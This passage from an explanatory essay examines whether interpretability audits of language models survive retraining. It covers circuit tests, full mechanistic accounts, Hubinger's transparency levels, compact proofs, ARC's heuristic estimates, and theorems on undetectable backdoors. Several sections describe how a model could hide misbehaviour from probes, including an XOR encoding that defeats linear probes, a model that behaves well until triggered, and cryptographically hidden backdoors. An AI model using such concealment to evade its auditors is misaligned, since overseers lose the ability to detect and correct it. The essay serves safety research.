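None of these circuit studies retrained a model to pass a circuit test, so they give no repair or concealment rate for circuits. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) comes nearest. It fine-tuned a model on the task with Mary and John and found that, as training went on, the rest of the model compensated better for the loss of one name mover. The training did not penalize what a circuit showed, but the result suggests that fine-tuning can add redundancy. A circuit that was nearly complete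 before retraining might then be much less complete afterwards.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised individual features instead of a circuit. The features had passed intervention tests, but the misalignment eventually returned. Showing that a component causes a behaviour is evidently not enough to make that component a durable signal if the model can learn to produce the behaviour another way.

In a direct test, researchers would take models with known faults and penalise the circuit behind each fault until the penalised parts are inactive. They would then extract a new circuit from scratch for each model and check the model's behaviour separately. Among the models that still misbehave, they would count how many yield a faithful circuit with no sign of the fault, and how many fail the faithfulness or completeness test. If nearly all of them fail at least one of those two tests, the argument for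 circuits is right.

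## The argument that full understanding cannot be satisfied without changing behaviour

A circuit test can mislead an auditor because parts of the network outside the circuit may take over its function. A full mechanistic account of the sales assistant would cover everything that affects its answers, so retraining couldn't move the fault to a place the auditor hasn't examined. It seems that the assistant could then pass only by becoming safe.

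### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Coverage: the account describes everything in the network that affects its behaviour on the inputs of interest.
2. Faithfulness: what the account states about the network is true.
3. Verdict: if the auditor passes an account, a network that works as the account describes behaves safely on those inputs.
4. Retraining: after any retraining the auditor makes a new account, and the first three premises hold for that one too.

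A retrained model that passes therefore behaves safely. If a retrained assistant still recommends the heater, something in the network produces that reply, and the new account includes it and describes it correctly. The auditor can tell from the account that the network would recommend the heater, so the auditor doesn't pass it. Every unsafe model fails in this way, so the concealment rate $h$ is zero. This holds even if the supplier retrains forty times or trains directly on the audit's verdict.

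The argument is valid, but its premises are close to restating its conclusion, and they must hold exactly. Suppose the auditor's method gives a wrong or incomplete account of just 1% of unsafe models. Of 100 unsafe assistants, one passes the first audit. The supplier retrains the other 99, and if repair is three times as common as concealment, about 25 of them end up unsafe and undetected. That number depends on the relative rates of repair and concealment, not on the original 1%. Concealment might be much rarer with a nearly full account than with a probe, but the argument doesn't establish this.

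### What a small gap can hold

Explaining 99.9% of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters leaves 8 million weights unexplained. Each neuron in the model's MLP layers uses about 12,000 weights to read from and write to the residual stream, so the unexplained weights could make up about 650 neurons. A few neurons that respond to a particular discount code and push the reply towards a recommendation might be enough to produce the lie about the heater.

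Measuring coverage by performance has the same problem. Suppose the account predicts the assistant's text perfectly except in one conversation in 100,000, where it is wrong by 10 nats per token. If the model's average loss is 2 nats per token, the account's average error is 0.0001 nats per token, or 0.005% of the loss. The account would score 99.995% and still omit the one behaviour the auditor is looking for.

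Parameter decomposition, the approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), avoids some of this. It splits the network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, whereas a sparse dictionary leaves part of each activation unexplained. But it identifies which components the network uses on each example, so if no example contains the discount code, a component that only the code activates would be in the sum without anyone knowing what it did.

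The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, uses a stricter standard, measured in bits. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC treats an explanation of such a network as an estimate of its accuracy, derived from its weights instead of from test runs. Each check along the way adds bits to a total if its result is surprising, and so does any accuracy that the estimate leaves unexplained. ARC considers its understanding full when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

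The smallest example is a model with 10 parameters that takes a list of two numbers as input. Checking the signs and sizes of its weights took 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in four regions of the input took another 4, and finding that two further pairs of coefficients match to one part in 2,048 took about 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly equals the optimisation that training supplied. The explanation predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

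This standard rules out listing everything a network does, because for a deep network the list would take more bits than the weights contain. But it applies to one quantity at a time, here accuracy on normally distributed inputs. If training had also put ten bits into a misbehaviour that barely affected accuracy, a full explanation of the accuracy wouldn't need to mention it, so an auditor needs a full explanation of some measure of safety.

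### Faithful on which inputs?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Researchers haven't agreed on one way to answer it, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. In practice, researchers compare the explanation with the network on a set of inputs, and the result depends heavily on which inputs they choose.

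Wang and colleagues' test of the GPT-2 circuit, for example, used average outputs from similar sentences, and such averages retain whatever the sentences have in common. If an auditor tested a heater circuit this way, the averages would still contain the information that the customer was asking about a heater. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes a stronger test that removes most of this shared information by averaging over all the text used in pretraining. Under this test, Gao's team explained behaviours about as complex as the GPT-2 one with half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the GPT-2 circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each. The comparison is imperfect because Gao's team trained new models to have few connections instead of explaining an existing one. Gao also says that every current method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers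 have thought of.

Even if the account and the assistant agree on a million random conversations, the 95% upper limit on their rate of disagreement is about 3 in a million, and that limit applies only to conversations like those in the sample. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay raised the related possibility that researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of inputs but none that holds for all of them. An auditor could work with these separate explanations as long as they also covered the inputs nobody had thought to sample.

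Deriving predictions from the weights would avoid sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that ARC can estimate the average output of MLPs with random weights, over normally distributed inputs, without running them. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, which would extend it to trained networks, to be much harder.

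### Reaching a verdict from a very long account

The dictionary that Anthropic's researchers used on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A person who spent one minute on each, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 250 years to finish, and would still not have looked at how any two features interact. A 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had already raised the question of how anyone could understand a model with so many features. AI readers could get through the list quickly, but the auditor would have to trust them, and if they wrongly flagged one harmless feature in 10,000, someone would have to investigate 3,000 false alarms.

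A reader also has to know what to look for. In the debate *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that listing every type of feature to rule out deception is very poorly specified. The sales assistant might have one mechanism that keeps replies short, one that puts a product's good points first and one that drops whatever comes last when space runs out. An auditor could reasonably approve each mechanism on its own. Together they would leave the fires out of the answer about the heater, even though no part of the network would represent an intention to deceive.

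Another commenter on Gao's essay doubted that a person could be certain of the answer to even a single question, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and the person would have to show that no structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer.

ARC hopes to replace the reader with a calculation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a method that would take a network and a description of its inputs and estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure, without needing even one example of a failure. Someone would still have to define failure precisely enough for the calculation.

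ARC currently aims to match the accuracy of random sampling for the same amount of computing, which wouldn't be enough for very rare failures. If an assistant fails on one input in a million, an estimate from 1,000 random inputs has a typical error of about 32 in a million. A formula that always returned zero would be off by only one in a million, so it would be more accurate than sampling but would never detect a failure.

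### A new account after every retraining

An accurate account of the old assistant may be false of the retrained one. Fine-tuning can leave most of a network doing what it did before, so an auditor might save work by describing only the changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They applied this to models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. If an auditor assumed that such training had worked and deleted the knowledge from the old account, the resulting account of the new model would be false.

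The fourth premise requires the method to succeed on whatever model the retraining produces, which takes more than repeating the work. As in extremal Goodhart, a method that has worked on every model tried so far may still fail on the unusual one that selection favours.

### Hubinger's levels of transparency

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Evan Hubinger (2022) treats this as a separate problem. He describes a tool as robust to training if it stays accurate when developers train directly on its output. In his example, a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a loss term that penalises the model when the tool shows this. If the tool is robust, the trained model really has stopped caring about coins, but otherwise it might still care about them without the tool detecting it.

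He also distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a part of the model and finding out what it does. Worst-case transparency means finding out whether some property exists anywhere in the model, which an auditor needs to do to rule out deception. Combining these distinctions gives eight levels, which he numbers roughly from easiest to hardest.

| | Understanding the finished model | Understanding how training changed it | Staying correct when developers train on the result |
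|---|---|---|---|
| Individual parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Whole model, if it isn't deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Whole model, even if it is deceptive | as hard as 7 | 7 | 8 |

"Deceptive" here means that the model understands its training and plays along to influence the outcome. A full mechanistic account of an ordinary model would reach level 4. Under Hubinger's definition, level 4 tools only have to work on models that normal training would produce, so level 4 doesn't include level 6. A method at level 4 can satisfy the first three premises of the argument above and fail the fourth.

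To keep training from exploiting a tool's flaws, he proposes that researchers understand each change gradient descent makes, as it makes it. A little calculus shows what they would be looking for. Let $s$ be the tool's reading of how much the model cares about coins, and $b$ how much it really does. A small training step that lowers $s$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla s$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation,

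$$\Delta s = -\eta\,|\nabla s|^2, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,\nabla b \cdot \nabla s$$

The step always lowers the reading, but it lowers the model's caring about coins, $b$, only if the two gradients point partly in the same direction. If they are perpendicular, the step only makes the reading misleading. Researchers cannot measure $b$ directly; if they could, they would train on it instead. They would have to work out from the network's mechanisms whether a step had weakened the model's interest in coins or only changed how the network represents it.

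In 2022 Hubinger described progress on level 3 as "essentially nonexistent", largely because research into why training makes particular changes had barely begun. As a first experiment, he suggested training a small model until some metric showed that all its attention heads only copy text, then checking whether the heads had found other ways to do more than copy. The later experiments on probes and dictionary features are of this type, but they mostly measured the results of training and didn't explain individual updates.

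ARC has a more recent plan that is similar to the proposal. According to Winer, ARC hopes to monitor training, detect structure as training adds it, use that structure to improve the estimate of catastrophic failure, and then optimise the model against the estimate. The last step puts the estimator under selection pressure, so it would have to stay accurate for every model the optimisation reaches.

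Hubinger thinks gradient descent is easier to counter than a deceptive model, because it moves in small, simple steps that researchers could in principle follow. He grants that it also has advantages, including direct access to all the weights and far more computing power. A deceptive model could use general strategies that require no knowledge of its own weights. It might, for example, decide to behave well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider. He therefore suggests using level 6 tools to prevent deception from developing, by training away something it requires, such as planning far ahead. This works only if the model can't become deceptive without the capability that was removed.

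### What it costs to hide a feature

A weaker argument doesn't require full understanding. A signal resists selection to the extent that the model needs the underlying information in readable form to perform its task. If hiding the information makes the model much worse at that task, training is more likely to change the behaviour instead.

Suppose the supplier penalises the assistant for lies that the signal detects, and training settles on whichever of three options has the lowest loss. The assistant can keep telling detectable lies, for a loss of 1. It can become honest and make fewer sales, for a loss of 0.2. Or it can keep lying in a form that the signal misses. If hiding the lie takes only a small shift in the network's activations, for a loss of 0.01, the assistant will hide it. If hiding the lie means rebuilding much of the network's processing, for a loss of 0.5, the assistant will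 become honest. As in Nanda's argument about the easiest route, the penalty produces honesty as long as hiding has a higher loss than honesty. A supplier can therefore improve its audit by lowering the loss from honesty, for instance by no longer rewarding sales of dangerous products.

Durability is therefore a matter of degree. An exact full account is the extreme case, because nothing can be hidden from it. Probes are less durable, and how much less depends on how the developer uses them. A frozen probe is easy to evade, as the September 2026 experiments showed. Evading every new probe the developer might fit is harder, because the network has to make the information unreadable to any linear probe, and its own later layers also begin by reading activations through linear maps.

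The cost may still be small. Let $a$ be 1 if the heater is dangerous and 0 if it isn't, and let $k$ be an unrelated bit that is 0 and 1 equally often. The network could store $k$ and a second number, $x$, which is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $k$ is 1. Every linear probe for $a$ on these two numbers would then have an AUROC of 0.5, although a well-placed threshold could still classify three of the four combinations correctly. A later layer can recover $a$ exactly with one extra neuron:

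$$a = x + k - 2\max(0,\ x + k - 1)$$

The network needs a copy of that neuron everywhere it uses information about the danger, and unless it uses the neuron's output immediately, a probe on that layer could read the information again. Information that many parts of the network use is therefore harder to hide, particularly from an auditor who checks every layer. It's unclear whether gradient descent would find a code like this, since a partial version might bring little benefit.

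The features hardest to hide are often poor evidence of misbehaviour. An honest assistant needs to know that the heater is dangerous, just as a dishonest one does, because otherwise it couldn't warn anyone. A feature for "withholding information" would distinguish the two, but the dishonest assistant may be able to do without it. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, misalignment eventually returned without the 20 penalised features, so it evidently didn't depend on them.

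The difficulty of hiding from interpretability tools may also depend on when they are used. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* records two opposing intuitions from a small discussion group in 2022. Nanda doubted that the tools would survive use in training and was more excited about auditing finished models, since a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented. He compared the model to a person whose mind sophisticated aliens can read. Others thought that a sophisticated deceiver would have to develop from a crude one, which the tools could detect, so using them in training might prevent deception from developing. On that view, hiding is hardest early in training, when the model hasn't yet learned how to do it.

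### Nanda's objection and some replies

In 2025 Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor any other current approach will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent AI. He was responding to a kind of argument he had once accepted, made for example by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). It usually holds that a deceptive AI can fake its words much more easily than its thoughts. Nanda replied that people who reason this way forget to hold interpretability to the strict standard they apply to behavioural tests.

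Several of his reasons correspond to the premises. Current tools miss things, and without a ground truth, nobody can tell how much they miss. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases as well as some clean structure. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part but isn't sure. Nobody knows whether showing that a model has no mechanism for deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

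By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. For comparison, suppose 10% of a supplier's assistants are unsafe, and the supplier wants to be 99.9% confident that an assistant is safe after it passes a single audit. If safe assistants always pass, the audit can miss at most 0.9% of unsafe ones. To show this with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to test about 330 separate unsafe models and catch all of them. The result would still apply only to models that nobody had selected for passing.

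One commenter answered that a developer who understands 99.9% of a model could run only that part. This is a good reply because the coverage premise would then be true by construction. At present, though, the model would lose much of its performance, if Bushnaq is right about how much is lost when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces even one layer's activations. Another commenter said that published explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of a model they address. Nanda added that a reconstruction can contain information missing from its labels, for instance in the exact strengths of its features, and that many individually understandable pieces could still combine into something harmful.

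Gao's case for ambitious work doesn't require certainty. He compares current methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Developers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. A supportive commenter thought ambitious methods might resist obfuscation better than simpler ones under the same selection pressure, as the cost argument would predict. But another warned that an AI might encrypt its thoughts, and a third said that compensating components like those in GPT-2 make even informal arguments about a model's behaviour unreliable.

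Nanda concluded that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. But he said he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve if they worked on interpretability before superintelligence arrived.

### How far full accounts have come

In January 2026 the largest AlgZoo network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next one it had seriously studied has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons roughly do and used the idea to hand-build a larger network that reaches 99%. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one, so knowing a good way to do the task didn't explain how the trained network does it. A reader who took up ARC's challenge found a simple formula that closely fits four of the neurons, but it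 came from observing them on sample inputs, and ARC's standard requires deriving their behaviour from the weights.

Work on larger networks has produced broader but shallower accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations are its two poles) in Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, have one main job. Only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He also retrained InceptionV1, an older image model, with an improved architecture, and calls the result the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

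If these estimates hold up, they remove one of the main reasons to think full accounts of large models are impossible. They are still a long way from satisfying the coverage premise. In a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% of poles would be 40,000 to 80,000, and describing what each neuron does doesn't show what the neurons do in combination. Few large teams now aim directly at complete accounts. As Lindsey explained, Anthropic's team has followed Google DeepMind's towards nearer goals.

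## Proofs about networks and limits from complexity theory

A proof about a network only has to establish one property, so it doesn't require a full account of the network. Suppose the supplier has a proof that its sales assistant mentions every known hazard in its answers to at least 95% of a fixed list of 10,000 customer questions. If the proof is sound, the statement is true whether this is the supplier's first assistant or its fortieth, and even if the supplier trained the assistant specifically to make the proof succeed.

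### Where the selection pressure goes

A proof of this kind can have two parts. A program computes a number $C(M)$ from the weights of a network $M$, and a general argument establishes that

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of that design}$$

The inequality also holds for the strange networks that selection can produce. Retraining may lower $C(M)$ until the proof no longer establishes anything useful, but it can't produce a false pass. The concealment rate for the proved property is therefore zero, and the supplier can safely train on $C(M)$ itself and then only has to rerun the program on the new weights. This assumes that the program has no bugs, since selection could otherwise favour networks that exploit them.

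Selection can still affect whatever the proved statement leaves out. A bound of 95% allows failures on up to 500 of the 10,000 questions. If the supplier also rewards sales, retraining will favour assistants that lie on the 500 questions where lying increases sales most, and the proof will still succeed. An assistant that forgets 500 warnings at random gets the same bound. The proof also doesn't cover questions outside the list. If all safe assistants and 30% of unsafe ones satisfy the proved statement, the proof provides only 1.7 bits of evidence of safety, and selection can reduce this by raising the 30%.

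A property can also be proved without providing any evidence about the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a sparse dictionary so badly fitted that the same harmless features are active on every input. An auditor could easily prove that rephrasing a question never changes the active features, but only because no input changes them.

### Compact proofs for small transformers

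Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much it helps to understand a network's mechanism when proving things about the network. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The team ran 102 proof strategies on each.

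A computer can check all $64^4$ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. That is a proof, but it requires no understanding of the network and quickly becomes impossible for longer lists. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how one network did the task and confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

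One proof uses the fact that such a network handles a list correctly if it handles certain simpler lists correctly. Each simpler list has the same largest number and the same last number as the original, and at most one other number taken from it. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every case by replacing parts of the network with simpler approximations and bounding the error.

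| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all the simpler lists | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the network's matrix products | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but it leaves about 790,000 lists uncovered. The networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers in each proof that must be measured directly because the interpretation doesn't explain them. There are about a billion when every list is checked, and about 16,000 in the second proof. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length,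 the bounds were tighter for networks that the interpretation fitted better.

The main obstacle was that small errors add up. Suppose a layer adds 1,000 unexplained terms, each 0.01 in size. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. But unless we can prove that they cancel, the bound has to allow for a total of 10, and the next layer may increase it further. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated several matrices separately before multiplying them. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

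### Extensions since 2024

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to the MLPs of networks that do modular addition. Earlier explanations had described such an MLP by evaluating it on every possible input, which the paper counts as no understanding at all. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations. Its proof builds an idealised network from the interpretation, establishes how far that network scores right answers above wrong ones, and bounds how much the real network can differ from it. This gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks.

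Somebody had to write each of these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the dictionary's error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

Here $e_l$ is the new error at that layer, and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. With $K_l = 2$ in every layer, an error at the start could grow about a million-fold after 20 layers. The resulting bounds are useful for single MLP layers but vacuous for a whole model, even a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters.

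Other researchers have borrowed methods from the verification of ordinary neural networks. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on a sparse dictionary's error in reconstructing one layer's activations when words are replaced with synonyms. Retraining GPT-2's dictionary with the proof in mind cut the limit by about 90% at one layer, but they could still prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest. Part of the reason is that GPT-2 is fragile. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next predicted token 21% of the time. Existing verifiers also can't follow a whole set of inputs through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff had to construct the set separately at each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention that likewise hold only near a given input. An auditor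 could use such a proof to rule out some rewordings of a question about the heater, but not a question that nobody had thought of.

### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact. ARC instead wants to assume that parts don't interact unless someone has given a reason to think they do. The result is a heuristic explanation, a best guess that may change when someone finds more structure. Similarly, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but people estimate that they are because they know of no pattern that suggests otherwise.

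ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures the quality of such an explanation with the same count of bits that ARC applied to the AlgZoo networks:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains}$$

The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output has an even chance of being false, so the surprise is 256 bits. The first step in explaining this is to notice that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so each output now adds only $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits, of surprise. The next step is to notice two patterns that relate the top half of the circuit to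 the bottom half.

| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With all the patterns together, the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true. This explanation is also a proof, while the two before it are only estimates. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit if AND is treated as the only alternative, but there is no agreed way to choose the alternatives for a real network.

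Heuristic explanations would be most useful for estimating the chance of very rare failures. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each holding on one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. An auditor who knows the three conditions and that they are independent needs about three million samples to estimate their rates, while observing a catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$. There is some evidence that such estimates can work. For the networks that pick the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. Hilton reports that for wide MLPs with random weights, the estimates were sometimes within 30% of the truth for events 100 times too rare for sampling with the same compute.

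Unlike proofs, these estimates can become wrong under selection. Suppose retraining creates a shared trigger, such as a discount code, that accounts for one in a thousand of the cases where each condition holds. Each condition still holds on one input in a million, so the estimate remains $10^{-18}$. But the true chance is now about $10^{-9}$, a billion times higher, and three million samples would almost certainly not include a case. If the supplier keeps whatever gets a low estimate, it may be selecting for structure that nobody has pointed out.

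To prevent this, ARC plans to detect structure as training adds it, and conjectures that for any training method there is a way to build the explanation with a similar amount of compute. An older, more basic problem is also unsolved. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether any estimator could accept all the intuitively valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

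### What no efficient audit can detect

Complexity theory sets limits on audits, whatever interpretability method they use. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

In one of the oldest results, from 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no efficient method can rewrite every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. This is partly good news for auditors, because reading the code of some programs will always give an advantage, though a particular network need not be one of those programs. Researchers then pursued a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that no efficient method can tell which of two identically behaving programs an obfuscated version came from.

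Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change the output by slightly altering the input. They prove two kinds of theorem:

- If secure digital signatures exist, any classifier has a backdoored version that an efficient tester can't tell apart by queries. Even with access to both models, the tester can't find one input on which they differ.
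- For two simple types of model, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. One version assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the other that it's hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network.

On models covered by the second theorem, any efficient audit would pass backdoored models essentially as often as clean ones, so a pass would not be evidence that a model is clean. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for one class of deep networks, even unlimited computing power barely helps an audit distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. This part of the theorem does not assume that any computational problem is hard.

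An auditor has to judge a model as a whole. It may be easier to judge a single input while the model is running, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game. An attacker picks a function and then receives a randomly drawn trigger. The attacker changes the function's output on the trigger while altering it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the changed function with its trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing power, the highest chance of success the defender can guarantee is

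$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. For a neural network, $d$ is similar to the number of parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the changes would have to affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion for the defence to work reliably. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers this a reasonable assumption, because training would probably encounter and remove anything more common.

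The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and flags an input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model's answer. This is unlikely to work on a model that decides for itself when to misbehave, because its trigger isn't random and the new models might develop the same fault.

With limited computing power, the outcome depends on the type of function. Christiano and colleagues prove that any type of function that is efficiently learnable from examples is also efficiently defendable. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, there is no efficient defence in general for logic circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Looking inside can help in simpler cases, such as decision trees, which answer by following a path of yes-or-no questions. If inputs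 are uniformly random, a defender can flag those that take an unusually long path, and this requires no more work than running the tree once.

### Existing networks and networks that training finds

The theorems about backdoors show that certain networks exist and that someone with a secret could deliberately make one. They don't imply that ordinary training would ever produce one. ARC thinks training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the objects in its impossibility proof.

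Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem requires the trainer to control the random numbers used in training. A supplier that only chooses among finished assistants has very little control over them. If an honest training run had a $2^{-100}$ chance of producing an undetectable backdoor, choosing from 1,000 runs could raise that chance to about $2^{-90}$ at most. Training directly on an audit signal has no comparable limit.

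Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that training data can't teach a model a secret rule for when to misbehave if the rule is too hard to learn from labelled examples. The proof assumes that the rule affects training only through the examples' labels. If training succeeds, the finished model applies the rule, so the training procedure has learned it from those labels. A defender could then reconstruct the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender succeeded together on an easy rule, and both stayed at chance on a cryptographically hard one.

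An auditor can't rely on this alone, because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing the rule, which is a different problem from detecting that a model has one.

The theorems also describe a much stronger form of hiding than most models would need. A network needs cryptographically strong hiding to escape every efficient audit, but it can escape a frozen probe with a small shift in its activations, which training can easily produce. ARC likewise thinks trained networks could plausibly be obfuscated in an informal sense, since people still understand so little of them. ARC suggests that auditors watch training as well as its result. In its impossibility proof, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the change.

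### Whether the 2026 results change the assumptions

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI and Anthropic both published disproofs in October 2026, and a simpler one followed by late November, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Voss reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026) that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than $10^{10000}$ variables.

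None of the theorems above assumes the hypothesis. They concern efficient audits, and an algorithm can refute the hypothesis without being efficient in that sense. One that took $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps would refute it but would still need about $2^{102}$ steps for 1,024 variables. Researchers still assume that the planted clique problem is hard, even though it has an algorithm far faster than exponential, because that algorithm isn't efficient either. A proof that P equals NP would undermine all the hardness assumptions here, but whether P equals NP remains an open question.

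In 2026, Daniel Simon challenged the hardness of lattice problems more directly by announcing an efficient quantum algorithm for them. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry showed in August that the algorithm can't work (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026), so this attempt doesn't refute the assumption that lattice problems are hard.

New results on elliptic curves might matter more. At the end of October, researchers in Bochum published a faster-than-exponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, according to a Slovak-language news item by kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Many signature schemes in use depend on this problem, but Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem only requires that some secure scheme exists. Indistinguishability obfuscation is more exposed, because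 the well-studied assumptions from which Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build it in 2021 include one about special elliptic curves that has to hold even against some faster-than-exponential attacks. Such attacks on those curves were already known, so whether the new algorithm breaks the assumption depends on how fast it is. If it does, Christiano and colleagues' theorem about logic circuits will still be valid, but there will be less reason to believe its premise.
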